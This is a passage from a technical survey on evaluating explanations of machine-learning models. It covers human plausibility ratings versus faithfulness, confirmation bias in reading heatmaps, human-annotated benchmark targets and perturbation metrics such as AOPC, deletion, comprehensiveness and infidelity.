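*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) included groups without explanations. The researchers first asked 40 people to answer questions about short texts and justify their answers, either by highlighting words or in writing. Another 136 people then judged eight answers each, four of them wrong. Depending on the group, they saw an attribution from integrated gradients, an attribution from a version of LRP adapted to language models, the human highlights, a highlight of the answer alone, a written explanation, or no explanation. The researchers told the judges that the answers and explanations came from an AI. The attributions came from a BERT model with about 335 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

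Participants accepted 515 of the 544 correct answers and 261 of the 544 wrong ones (48%). The explanations were probably not the main reason they accepted so many wrong answers, although the rate is similar to that in HIVE. On the questions used for highlights, people judged 95 of 120 answers correctly without an explanation, 97 of 120 with integrated gradients, 87 of 120 with LRP and 92 of 128 with human highlights. These differences were not statistically significant, but with only about 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

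The ratings differed more, with the human highlights scoring 1.2 points higher than integrated gradients on a five-point scale of helpfulness. The people who made these highlights were justifying their own answers, so the highlights contain no information about BERT and could be faithful to it only by coincidence. The ratings may still be right, because participants were asked how much the explanation helped them check the answer, and pointing to the right sentence does help with that. They rated highlighting only the answer about as helpful. It would be a mistake to use such ratings as evidence of faithfulness.

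Participants also rated the human highlights higher in quality than those from integrated gradients, but only when the answer was correct. Pafla and colleagues take this as a sign that people agree on which words ought to be highlighted. They use the term "explanation confirmation bias" for judging an explanation by how well it matches such expectations. But they didn't ask participants in advance which words they expected, so the agreement remains an interpretation.

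They also admit to having the bias. When they looked through the machine attributions before the study, they thought highly of those that marked the words they would have marked, and were disappointed and frustrated by the others. This is an anecdote, but it concerns researchers choosing explanations for a study, a stage few papers report.

Participants who trusted the AI more did worse at judging its answers (a correlation of −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). This is partly due to the study design, in which half of the answers were wrong, so being suspicious helped. The result might reverse with a model that is nearly always right.

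### Comparing ratings with people's own explanations

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, recorded what people expected. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Their dataset, PASTA, contains 24 annotators' ratings of explanations that 20 explainers produced for 1,000 images. One question asked whether the explanation was consistent with how the annotator would explain the class, and another asked whether it could be trusted. The answers were highly correlated, with averages of 2.83 and 2.82 out of 5. The annotators may have used their own explanation as the standard for trust. But they answered both questions in one sitting, so a general impression of the picture could have influenced both answers.

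Fifteen of the annotators also wrote down what made them recognise the class and drew boxes around the parts of the image that mattered. Some of PASTA's explainers return a list of concepts, such as "wheel" and "headlight". These lists got slightly higher ratings when they shared more words with the annotator's notes. Kazmierczak and colleagues infer that annotators favour explanations that fit their preconceptions.

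For heatmaps, however, ratings were not correlated with the amount of heat inside the annotator's own box. This measure is crude because a heatmap that is bright everywhere also has plenty of heat inside the box, so the lack of correlation doesn't rule out confirmation bias. But of the studies described here, this one compares ratings with recorded expectations most directly, and it found a slight effect for lists of concepts and none for heatmaps.

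The ratings were also nearly unrelated to faithfulness as Kazmierczak and colleagues measured it, by altering pixels and recording how much the model's confidence changed. Across four ways of altering them, the correlation between these faithfulness scores and answers to the trust question ranged from 0.03 to 0.11. The weak correlation could be due to flaws in the ratings or in the faithfulness scores, which have problems of their own, but these annotators' ratings are still a poor guide to whether a heatmap is faithful.

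### How researchers read the heatmaps of game-playing agents

Most participants in these studies were not experts. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers use heatmaps in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The agent here is a neural network that receives the screen of an Atari game and returns a score for each possible action. A heatmap shows which parts of the screen affected those scores.

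Of the 90 papers in one survey, 11 used heatmaps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. The survey extracted 46 claims from these 11 papers. All 46 were claims that the agent was focusing on the bright areas, and 40 also included an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further evidence. One team collected more heatmaps from repeated runs for one claim, and another team changed the game for the other two. A single paper, *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018), supplied 17 of the claims, so the survey may reflect the habits of a few groups more than those of the field.

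That paper describes a driving game in which the heatmap shifts from the other cars to the counter when few cars are left to overtake, and says that "the agent celebrates in advance". Another team wrote that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is hard to imagine an observation that would disprove such a claim. In their view, researchers expect a network to have learned human concepts, such as a ball or a tunnel, and read the heatmaps accordingly.

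One of the tested claims illustrates the kind of test that is missing elsewhere. Heatmaps suggested that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised its routes, so the researchers placed an extra pellet next to a familiar route. The agent went past without collecting it. If it had turned aside for the pellet, that would have been evidence against the claim, just as the triple 1, 2, 3 would have been evidence against the rule Wason's students had in mind.

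Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim in a form that can fail such a test:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\} \text{ are salient} \implies \text{the agent has learned } \{R\}, \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}.$$

They tested three claims of this form using ToyBox, a version of the Atari games in which the experimenter can set the game's state directly. Ordinary perturbation methods blur or cover pixels, which creates screens the game would never show. Moving an object within the game produces a normal screen.

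In Breakout, a ball bounces off a paddle and knocks out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The heatmap was bright at the tunnel, which fits a popular belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But the heatmap became dimmer at the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel left, and brighter when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

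The result refutes the general claim about tunnels but doesn't show that the heatmap was wrong. The network may have learned to respond to a gap only in certain places, and a faithful heatmap would then change as this one did. The mistake was to infer "the tunnel mattered" from "these pixels mattered".

In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the heatmaps were often as bright on the displayed score as on the player. One interpretation was that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's performance got worse to differing degrees, often because it died early. The brightness of the score hardly changed, so the same heatmap was compatible with quite different behaviour.

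They measured how closely changes in reward correlated with changes in brightness. For heatmaps made by masking objects, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. They call all but one insignificant, although their own table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The relationship is weak but not absent. The experiment also supports the heatmap on one point, because changing the score affected how the agent played.

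In heatmaps for the game Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed brighter, which suggested that the agent had learned to attend to nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, heatmaps made by masking objects showed no consistent relation between distance and brightness, but in those made by blurring regions, nearer enemies were somewhat brighter, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction, so the experiment did not support the causal explanation.

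Atrey and colleagues conclude that heatmaps are useful for finding hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their experiments support this conclusion, although testing three claims in two games can't show how many of the 46 published claims are wrong. The survey shows that researchers rarely looked for evidence that could have contradicted their claims, which is the behaviour Wason observed, but it did not measure what they expected beforehand.

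### When a program does the scoring

Together, the studies give good reason not to use human approval as a test of faithfulness. They provide much weaker evidence that people approve of explanations because the explanations match their expectations.

It is also unclear how far these findings apply to benchmarks such as the pointing game, where a program compares the heatmap with a box. People's expectations can still affect the results when an annotator draws the box or a researcher decides to treat it as the correct answer. How much they distort the results depends on how often the model's reasons differ from the annotator's, which none of these studies measured. Annotation-free criteria avoid the annotator's expectations, but researchers still choose the settings and may prefer those that give the ranking they expected.

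In PASTA, Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a model to predict human annotators' ratings of new explanations, then used it to choose the most appealing explanation for each image from several explainers. The chosen explanations had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all explainers, so choosing by appeal did not make the explanations less faithful by that measure.

They also built the predicted rating into RISE, an explainer that covers random parts of an image and weights each mask by the resulting class score. Their version used the weight

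$$w = \lambda\, S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1 - \lambda)\, S_{\text{class}},$$

where $S_{\text{PASTA}}$ is the predicted human rating and $S_{\text{class}}$ the class score. With some weight on each term, the heatmaps located objects slightly better. At $\lambda = 1$, where only the predicted rating counted, the heatmaps began to mark spurious areas and to leave out others. Kazmierczak and colleagues had warned that this setting ignores the model's behaviour.

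## The argument that human explanation targets reinforce expectations

A benchmark can favour the expected answer even if nobody ever looks at a heatmap, because the expectation is already in the human target. Critics of such targets argue roughly as follows:

1. A test of an explainer should measure how well its attributions fit the model.
2. Annotators fix a human target without looking at the model.
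3. Models sometimes rely on features that people don't expect.
4. A score against a human target therefore mixes two quantities, how far the model agrees with people and how accurately the explainer describes the model.
5. Choosing, tuning or training on that score favours explainers that return the expected answer, even where that answer is wrong about the model.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the second point in general terms: such scores compare an explanation with prior knowledge that is independent of the model $f$. The classic statement of the whole position is a set of guidelines by Jacovi and Goldberg, who tell researchers to state whether they are testing plausibility or faithfulness. They say tests of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already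 understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. The tests also should not use labels supplied by people, because these reflect what the model ought to do, and an explanation is just as necessary when the model gets the answer wrong. Under the guidelines, models that their designers call "inherently interpretable" have to pass the same tests as any other.

The reason for excluding human opinions is slightly too strong, because people can sometimes judge a heatmap without understanding the whole classifier. Researchers did this for a horse photograph by cutting out its copyright tag. But their judgment came from the edit rather than from looking at the heatmap, so the advice to exclude opinions still holds in practice.

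Jacovi and Goldberg's last guideline is not to infer faithfulness from how well people perform a task with the help of explanations. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

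*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a 2022 review, cites several papers with similar warnings about confusing plausibility with correctness. The distinction is still standard, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

### A calculation with two regions

Suppose that every photograph consists of an object and a background, and that the model relies on exactly one of them each time. It uses the object on a share $p$ of the photographs and the background on the rest. An explainer correctly names the region the model used with probability $a$. Its answer agrees with the outline of the object if the model used the object and the explainer is right, or if the model used the background and the explainer is wrong. So

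$$\text{agreement} = pa + (1-p)(1-a) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,a .$$

This score rises with $a$ only if $p$ is greater than 1/2. If $p$ is exactly 1/2, every such explainer scores 0.5, and if $p$ is smaller, more accurate explainers get lower scores. At $p = 0.6$, a perfect explainer scores 0.6 and one that guesses scores 0.5, so the score barely separates them. An explainer that always marks the object, without using the model, scores 1.0 but is right only 60% of the time.

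A larger $p$ does not remove the problem. The formula assumes that the explainer is equally accurate on both kinds of photograph, which is not true of one that always marks the object. Let $a_o$ be its accuracy when the model used the object and $a_b$ its accuracy when the model used the background. Then

$$\text{agreement} = p\,a_o + (1-p)(1-a_b), \qquad \text{accuracy} = p\,a_o + (1-p)\,a_b .$$

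Agreement falls as $a_b$ rises, unless the model never uses the background. With $p = 0.9$, an explainer that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of photograph scores 0.86. The explainer that always marks the object still scores 1.0, although it is right only 90% of the time and never shows that the model uses the background. A developer who picks the higher score gets the less accurate explainer, and all its errors are on the photographs where an explanation would be most useful.

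Real models combine features, and real heatmaps spread over both regions, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. Its size depends on how often models rely on unexpected features and whether real explainers favour the expected answer. Sarpong and Commey note that an explainer could in principle achieve a perfect IoU because it follows the annotation. PASTA's version of RISE came close to this when its designers gave all the weight to predicted human ratings.

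### Moving the heatmap while keeping the accuracy

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, showed how much such a score can depend on the model. They trained a network called DenseNet-121 on the CheXpert chest X-rays and then trained it further on 668 X-rays that radiologists had outlined. The additional training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \lVert g(f,x) - M(x) \rVert^2 ,$$

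where $g(f,x)$ is the heatmap, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $M(x)$ is 1 inside the radiologist's outline and 0 outside it. This pulls the heatmap into the outline. To push it out instead, they swapped the zeros and ones in $M$. They then measured the hit rate from the pointing game on X-rays that they had not used for training. The AUC in the table shows how well the network separates X-rays with the finding from those without it.

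| Finding | Network | AUC | Grad-CAM hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Heatmap pulled into the outline | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Heatmap pushed out | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Widened centre of the chest | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Heatmap pulled into the outline | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Heatmap pushed out | 0.87 | 0.00 |

For the widened chest, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.93 on one network and 0.00 on another, although both networks detected the condition equally well. A reader who used the hit rate to judge Grad-CAM would conclude that it was excellent on the first network and useless on the second.

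The additional training may have changed what the network relies on, in which case Grad-CAM could have been right about both versions. Or it may have changed the heatmaps while the network went on using much the same features, in which case Grad-CAM was wrong about at least one version. Baniecki and colleagues reported no test that could distinguish these possibilities, such as covering the outlined area and measuring the fall in the output. Their conclusion that these benchmarks primarily evaluate the model assumes more than the experiment shows. But in either case, the hit rate does not measure Grad-CAM's accuracy.

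The Grad-CAM results for these two findings were also unusually clear. In a larger experiment, Baniecki and colleagues combined three network designs with four other explainers, and compared the versions by the share of the highest-scoring pixels that lay inside the outline. For most combinations, the two versions differed by less than 0.1. The largest difference was 0.24, for a vision transformer explained by SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The network's accuracy was the same in both versions. For some other combinations, accuracy changed considerably, and the additional training mostly did not move the LRP heatmaps. Training therefore can't always move heatmaps, or move them without changing accuracy. The researchers also trained each model only once.

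### Training a model on human explanations

Baniecki and colleagues trained networks on human targets to expose a weakness of the score, while others have done so to try to improve the model. Training on a target changes the model, but using the target to score explainers does not, so the results are evidence about different things.

Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, trained small networks to decide whether a sentence mentions an event, or whether it contains the word that fills a blank in a question. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

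$$\lambda \sum_{i} \max\Big(0,\; -Z_i \sum_{j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{i,j}}\Big).$$

$Z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ belongs to the target explanation, and $X_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th number in the network's representation of that word. The penalty applies when the gradients for a target word add up to less than zero. Ghaeini and colleagues simulated the targets by reusing existing markings of event words and correct answers instead of asking people for explanations.

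To check the result, they counted how many target words had a positive gradient. They also removed the target words and recorded what share of its correct "yes" answers the network lost.

| Dataset | Target words with a positive gradient | Correct "yes" answers lost when target words are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Events (ACE) | 61.6% → 99.3% | 32.6% → 40.9% |
| Events (ERE) | 51.6% → 99.8% | 15.4% → 19.1% |
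| Missing names | 52.3% → 98.2% | 60.4% → 61.8% |
| Missing common nouns | 47.8% → 99.1% | 57.4% → 60.4% |

The arrows run from ordinary training to training with the penalty. The gradients went from matching the target about half the time to almost always. The networks' dependence on the target words rose much less, by 1.4 to 8.3 percentage points. Ghaeini and colleagues take this increase as confirmation that the network focuses more on the right words, and the results on all four datasets do point in that direction. But anyone who had seen only the gradients would have badly overestimated the change. A network can avoid the penalty with a tiny positive gradient for a target word, without relying on that word much more than before.

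Once a model has trained on a target, its agreement with that target mainly shows that the training worked. Evidence about why it makes its predictions has to come from other tests, such as removing words from the input or using data where a known shortcut fails. Sarpong and Commey suggest that such training can even provide evidence for an attribution method, if penalising the method's scores on a known shortcut stops the model from using that shortcut. That seems right, provided researchers measure success by the model's behaviour and not by the same attributions.

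### Accurate models usually look at the object

Defenders of human targets can reply that the copyright tag is memorable because it is unusual. A network that recognises hundreds of kinds of object in new photographs must mostly be using the objects, so $p$ is close to 1. An explainer that rarely finds the object is therefore probably a poor one.

This is a reasonable defence of human targets as a rough check, but test accuracy is weak evidence for a high $p$. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan trained a network to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, where nearly all the smiling people had black hair and nearly all the others had blond hair. The network was 93.6% accurate on test photographs with a similar imbalance but 66.2% accurate on a balanced set, because it had learned to use hair colour.

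Baniecki and colleagues cite experiments in which networks and radiologists relied on different features of the same medical images, which gives further reason for doubt. They add that this difference may be desirable, since people sometimes use machine learning to find patterns they don't yet know about.

### Comparing explainers on the same model

If a benchmark runs every explainer on one network, $p$ is the same for all of them, so any difference in their scores comes from the explainers, but not necessarily from their accuracy. An explainer can gain agreement by being right about the object more often or by being wrong about the background more often, and the score doesn't show which. Ranking by agreement gives the same order as ranking by accuracy if each explainer is as accurate on one kind of photograph as on the other and $p$ is above 1/2. Establishing both conditions requires knowing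 what the model used.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found almost no correlation between agreement and faithfulness within GPT-2 or within models from DeepSeek and Mistral (below 0.04 in absolute value). It used e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that is also in DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark. Agreement was the IoU between the top fifth of the words in each attribution and the words humans had marked. To measure faithfulness, Basu and Chakraborty kept only that top fifth, recorded how much of the model's prediction survived, and counted how many of 50 random selections of the same size did worse.

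With about 400 examples per model, they would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more, but a weaker one remains possible. Each score also depends on only a few words, which adds noise that hides correlations. And their measure of faithfulness can change a great deal depending on whether the other words are deleted or replaced. Still, if agreement with people were a good substitute for faithfulness, some sign of a correlation should have appeared in at least one of the three models.

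### Whether users need plausible explanations

Someone might also reject the premise that only fit to the model matters. A faithful explanation is useless if nobody can understand it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes plausibility among its criteria because plausibility helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) goes further and treats plausibility as a precondition for understanding an explanation, and therefore for its usefulness.

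Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, argue against making plausibility a goal at all. They share Jacovi and Goldberg's worry about convincing but unfaithful explanations, but they also reject plausibility as a goal for explainers that are already faithful. If such an explainer keeps its faithfulness while becoming more plausible, the model itself has to reason more like a person, and they expect this to cost accuracy. (Ghaeini and colleagues saw no such cost, as accuracy rose slightly on all four of their datasets, though their tasks were simple.)

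In their argument about understanding, Jin and colleagues draw on their own study of neurosurgeons who used a model that grades brain tumours. The surgeons preferred heatmaps that missed some relevant areas to heatmaps that marked unexpected ones. A heatmap shows only where the model found its evidence, so surgeons have to work out for themselves what the evidence is and what it means, for instance that the marked area shows enhancement and that enhancement indicates a high-grade tumour. They can't do this for an unexpected area. Jin and colleagues conclude that the explanation should describe what the model found in an area, whether or not a surgeon would have chosen it. They compare this to asking an alien to speak a human language without telling it which words to say.

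Their argument about trust is the strongest part of the paper. Between people, a convincing explanation usually indicates a sound conclusion, but an explainer optimised for plausibility also gives convincing explanations for wrong predictions. Users who notice this stop trusting the model, while those who miss it accept the model's errors and do no better than the model alone. Jin and colleagues therefore want explanations to be plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong, and would measure the correlation between plausibility and correctness.

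However, Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary explainer would do extremely well on that correlation while misdescribing the model every time. Jin and colleagues also require explanations to be truthful, and this example shows that the requirement is necessary. They overstate their case when they call plausibility "always ineffective" for making models understandable, because their neurosurgeons found plausible heatmaps easier to interpret. That finding is a good reason to measure plausibility separately, but agreement with an outline still doesn't measure faithfulness.

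### Using annotations to test the model

An explanation's agreement with a human target depends on both what the model relies on and how faithfully the explainer shows it. If there is independent reason to trust the explainer, low agreement therefore suggests that the model relies on something unexpected. Bach and colleagues used the PASCAL VOC bounding boxes in this way, and later work has built tools based on the idea.

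In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) compare the set $S$ of features an explainer selects with the set $G$ that people marked. They compute IoU, recall ($|G \cap S|/|G|$) and precision ($|G \cap S|/|S|$), then combine these scores with whether the prediction was correct to define eight patterns. For example, a correct prediction with almost no overlap suggests the context alone was enough for the model, as when a network recognised a snowmobile by the rider's helmet.

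Shared Interest describes a half-hour session in which a dermatologist examined LIME explanations for a network that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign. After seeing how often LIME selected surrounding skin or foreign objects, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." Some of the foreign objects appeared only in pictures of benign lesions, which was good reason to suspect a shortcut. But when LIME selected both the lesion and the skin around it, the dermatologist wondered whether the network had detected changes too subtle for a doctor to see, since cancer cells can spread beyond the visible edge. Either interpretation could be right. The Shared Interest method can find the pictures that need an interpretation, but choosing between interpretations takes another test, such as editing the pictures.

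A second session shows how easily a test of the model becomes a test of the explainer. Boggust and colleagues worked with a developer of Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), a method that picks out a small set of words that is enough for the model to reach nearly the same prediction. The model predicted ratings from beer reviews. Most of the words SIS selected were inside the passages that people had marked, which increased the developer's confidence in SIS. But the overlap would be just as high for a method that ignored the model and picked typical beer words. SIS has better support than that, because it checks its selections on the model. The session was more informative about the model and the data, because it revealed correct predictions that relied on the single word "beautiful" and reviews that people had annotated wrongly.

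Bang and colleagues average such scores over a whole dataset and report the result as a property of the model, which they call explanation alignment. In one experiment, they added a small coloured square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network on pictures in which the colour matched the digit and another on pictures with random colours, and used the gradient as the explainer.

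| Training pictures | Accuracy, matching colours | Accuracy, random colours | Peak on the digit | Peak on the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0% |
| Matching colours | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 93.7% |

The heatmaps correctly showed which network used the square. We know this because that network's accuracy collapsed when the colours became random, a test that involves neither heatmaps nor annotations. In the smile experiment, the heatmap of the network that relied on hair colour never peaked on the mouth. But the heatmap of the comparison network, trained on balanced photographs, peaked there only 26.3% of the time. Without the other network for comparison, that low rate might well have looked like evidence of a shortcut.

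The choice of target matters just as much. Bang and colleagues trained three smile detectors in the same way on the balanced photographs, and all three were 92% or 93% accurate. One detector's heatmaps peaked on the mouth in 84% of pictures, another's in 39%, and the third's in only 0.2%, with most of its peaks on the nose. If the mouth were the only target, the third detector would appear to be using a shortcut, although cheeks and noses also move when people smile.

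They also computed alignment for 195 networks that classify ImageNet photographs. The average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with the gradient as the explainer and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which they could apply to only 150 of the networks. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, which Bang and colleagues attribute at least partly to the blocky heatmaps that the gradient produces for transformers. Alignment therefore partly reflects the explainer even when it is used to measure models, and using the same explainer throughout doesn't solve the problem if that explainer works better on some network designs than on others.

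### Stating the expectation in advance

A human expectation can be treated as a hypothesis that the evidence might contradict, rather than as the correct answer. Cinà, Fernandez-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, give the example of a clinician who sees heatmaps highlighting fat in the liver and concludes that the model has learned about fatty liver disease. They want the clinician to write down that interpretation and test it on many cases.

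Their procedure starts from one input, its attribution, and a hypothesis $\theta$ about what the attribution means. If the hypothesis is right, inputs that satisfy $\theta$ should have similar attributions, and other inputs should have different ones. They rank all inputs by how close their attributions are to the original one, then use AUC to measure how well this ranking separates the inputs that satisfy $\theta$ from the rest. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. They also report the median distance between the attributions, because a good ranking doesn't guarantee that the attributions are close together.

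They first applied this to an artificial three-column table in which the third column determines whether the first raises or lowers the output. They hypothesised that a model trained on the table had learned this, so that a negative value in the first column raises the output when the third is 0. With SHAP, the AUC was 0.99, but the median distance was fairly large (0.20). They then noticed that the second column, which was irrelevant to the hypothesis, was affecting the distances. Without it, the median distance fell to 0.09 and the AUC to 0.92. The change makes sense, but they made it after seeing the result, and that freedom allows people to find what they expect. A stricter test would fix both the hypothesis and the distance measure in advance.

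In another experiment, a network had to decide whether the red shape in a picture was big or small compared with the other shapes, and it was 91.5% accurate. Cinà and colleagues tested one hypothesis that at least 10% of the total absolute SHAP value lay on the red shape and another that less than 5% did. Both had high AUCs, and they concluded from the small shares that the network was not focusing on the red shape as it should. When they included the largest and smallest shapes, which together with the red one determine the answer, the share was still usually below half. They took this as a strong sign of a shortcut.

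It is good that the procedure led them to a conclusion they had not hoped for, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. They defined both the hypotheses and the distances by the share of SHAP values on the shapes. Two pictures with less than 5% on the red shape necessarily have similar shares for that shape, so a high AUC was almost guaranteed. The share also depends on the shape's size, so a shape that fills 2% of the picture and receives 4% of the total would count as neglected, even though its value per pixel is twice the picture's average. The experiment with the table is a better model for such tests because its hypothesis concerned the inputs and its distance concerned the attributions, so the two could have failed to match.

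Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure assumes the explanations are reasonably faithful. If SHAP misrepresents the network, a hypothesis can match the attributions perfectly and still be wrong about the network. The researchers who placed an extra pellet beside Ms. Pac-Man's route avoided this problem because they stated their hypothesis about the agent's behaviour and tested it by changing the game.

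## Scoring an explanation by removing the features it names

Editing one horse photograph by hand can confirm one explanation. Grading an explainer requires running the same experiment on thousands of photographs, with fixed rules for which parts to change and how to combine the results. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) sets out such rules. It starts from the premise that a heatmap shows which parts of an image matter to the classifier's decision, unlike a segmentation mask, which separates an object from its background. Its example is a handwritten 3. A mask of the digit covers all the ink, but much of that ink would also be there in an 8 or a 9. The blank space on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke, is some of the best evidence that the digit is a 3, so a good heatmap may mark it even though a mask would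 not.

### Region perturbation

Their method, region perturbation, works on one image as follows:

1. Compute the heatmap for the class that the network predicts.
2. Divide the image into small squares and sort them by their heatmap scores.
3. Replace the highest-scoring square with random colours and record the class score.
4. Do the same to the next square, leaving the earlier replacements in place, and continue until $L$ squares are gone.

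If $x^{(0)}$ is the original image and $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ replacements, the result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets denote the average over all images. Suppose a class score of 10 falls to 6, 3 and 2 as an explainer's top three squares disappear. The AOPC is $(0 + 4 + 7 + 8)/4 = 4.75$. Another explainer might name the same squares in a different order, so that the score falls to 9, 6 and 2, for an AOPC of 3.25. Both end with the same image, but the first explainer put the more important squares first.

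Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012, which mostly shows objects, and MIT Places and SUN397, which show scenes. Each square was 9 by 9 pixels, or 0.157% of the image, so 100 removals altered 15.7% of it. They repeated the random replacements ten times. As a control, they removed squares in random order.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution and then by sensitivity heatmaps, which show the size of the gradient at each pixel. The sensitivity heatmaps did worse than random order on SUN397, but with the same network they beat random order on MIT Places, at least for the first removals. Samek and colleagues point out that the network was trained on MIT Places, so the SUN397 images were unlike its training data and its gradients on them might mean little. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the two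 collections may differ in other ways.

AOPC also depends on the images and the network. On both scene collections, the explainers beat random order by much less than on ILSVRC2012, probably because almost any part of a cluttered scene contains some evidence. In another experiment, AOPC tracked a network's performance during training. An explainer's AOPC is therefore meaningful only in comparison with those of other explainers on the same network and images.

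### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (2018), the paper that introduced the explainer of that name, proposed two similar scores. Let $x_{-k}$ be the image without its $k$ highest-scoring pixels and $x_{+k}$ an empty image to which only those pixels have returned. With $d$ pixels in total,

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x_{+k}),$$

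where $f$ is the probability of the class. A good explainer has low deletion, because the probability drops quickly, and high insertion, because it rises quickly. Deletion contains the same information as AOPC. If both used the same removals and the same output, AOPC would equal the original output minus the average height of the deletion curve. In practice, deletion continues until the whole image is gone, while Samek and colleagues stopped after about a sixth of it.

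*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) extends these scores from classifiers to object detectors, which find objects in an image as well as naming them. It measures how similar the detector's output on the altered image remains to the original detection, instead of tracking a probability.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp heatmaps do better on deletion, and spread-out ones do better on insertion, where secondary details help fill in a black image. RISE does especially well on insertion. The paper recommends deletion because the first images in deletion stay close to the original, whereas insertion starts from a black one. That reason is sensible, but the recommendation also favors the paper's own explainer, which scores best on deletion.

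### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explainers for text select a rationale $r$ without ranking its words. DeYoung and colleagues score such a selection by removing it and by keeping nothing else:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r),$$

where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class. High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low sufficiency, which is confusing at first because a low number means that the rationale suffices.

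The table shows the two scores for a simple example with two binary features. It scores the rationale $\{x_1\}$ at the input $(1, 1)$ for four models. Removing a feature means setting it to 0.

| Model | Comprehensiveness of {x₁} | Sufficiency of {x₁} |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

For OR, both scores are 0. A sufficiency of 0 is the best possible, since $x_1$ alone is enough for the full output. A comprehensiveness of 0 means that removing $x_1$ does not change the output, since $x_2$ still produces it. Comprehensiveness is also 0 for the model that uses only $x_2$, where the rationale is wrong. Comprehensiveness alone therefore cannot distinguish a wrong explanation from a correct explanation of a model that has a backup feature.

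The rationale $\{x_1, x_2\}$ gets a perfect 1 and 0 for every model in the table, including the two that don't use one of the features. A rationale that names the entire input always gets perfect scores, so the scores can only compare rationales of similar length.

### Infidelity

Deletion uses only the order of the features. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proposes a score that also uses the size of each attribution:

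$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

$I$ is a random perturbation, a list of amounts to subtract from the features. The attribution $\phi$ implies that the output will fall by $I \cdot \phi$, while the actual fall is $f(x) - f(x - I)$. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

The result depends heavily on which perturbations the researcher chooses. In the earlier example, $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the gradient gave $(1, 1)$ and integrated gradients gave $(1/2, 1/2)$ or $(0, 1)$, depending on the baseline. Setting one or both features to 0 always lowers the output by 1.

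| Attribution | Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | Infidelity, removing both together | Infidelity, all three removals equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
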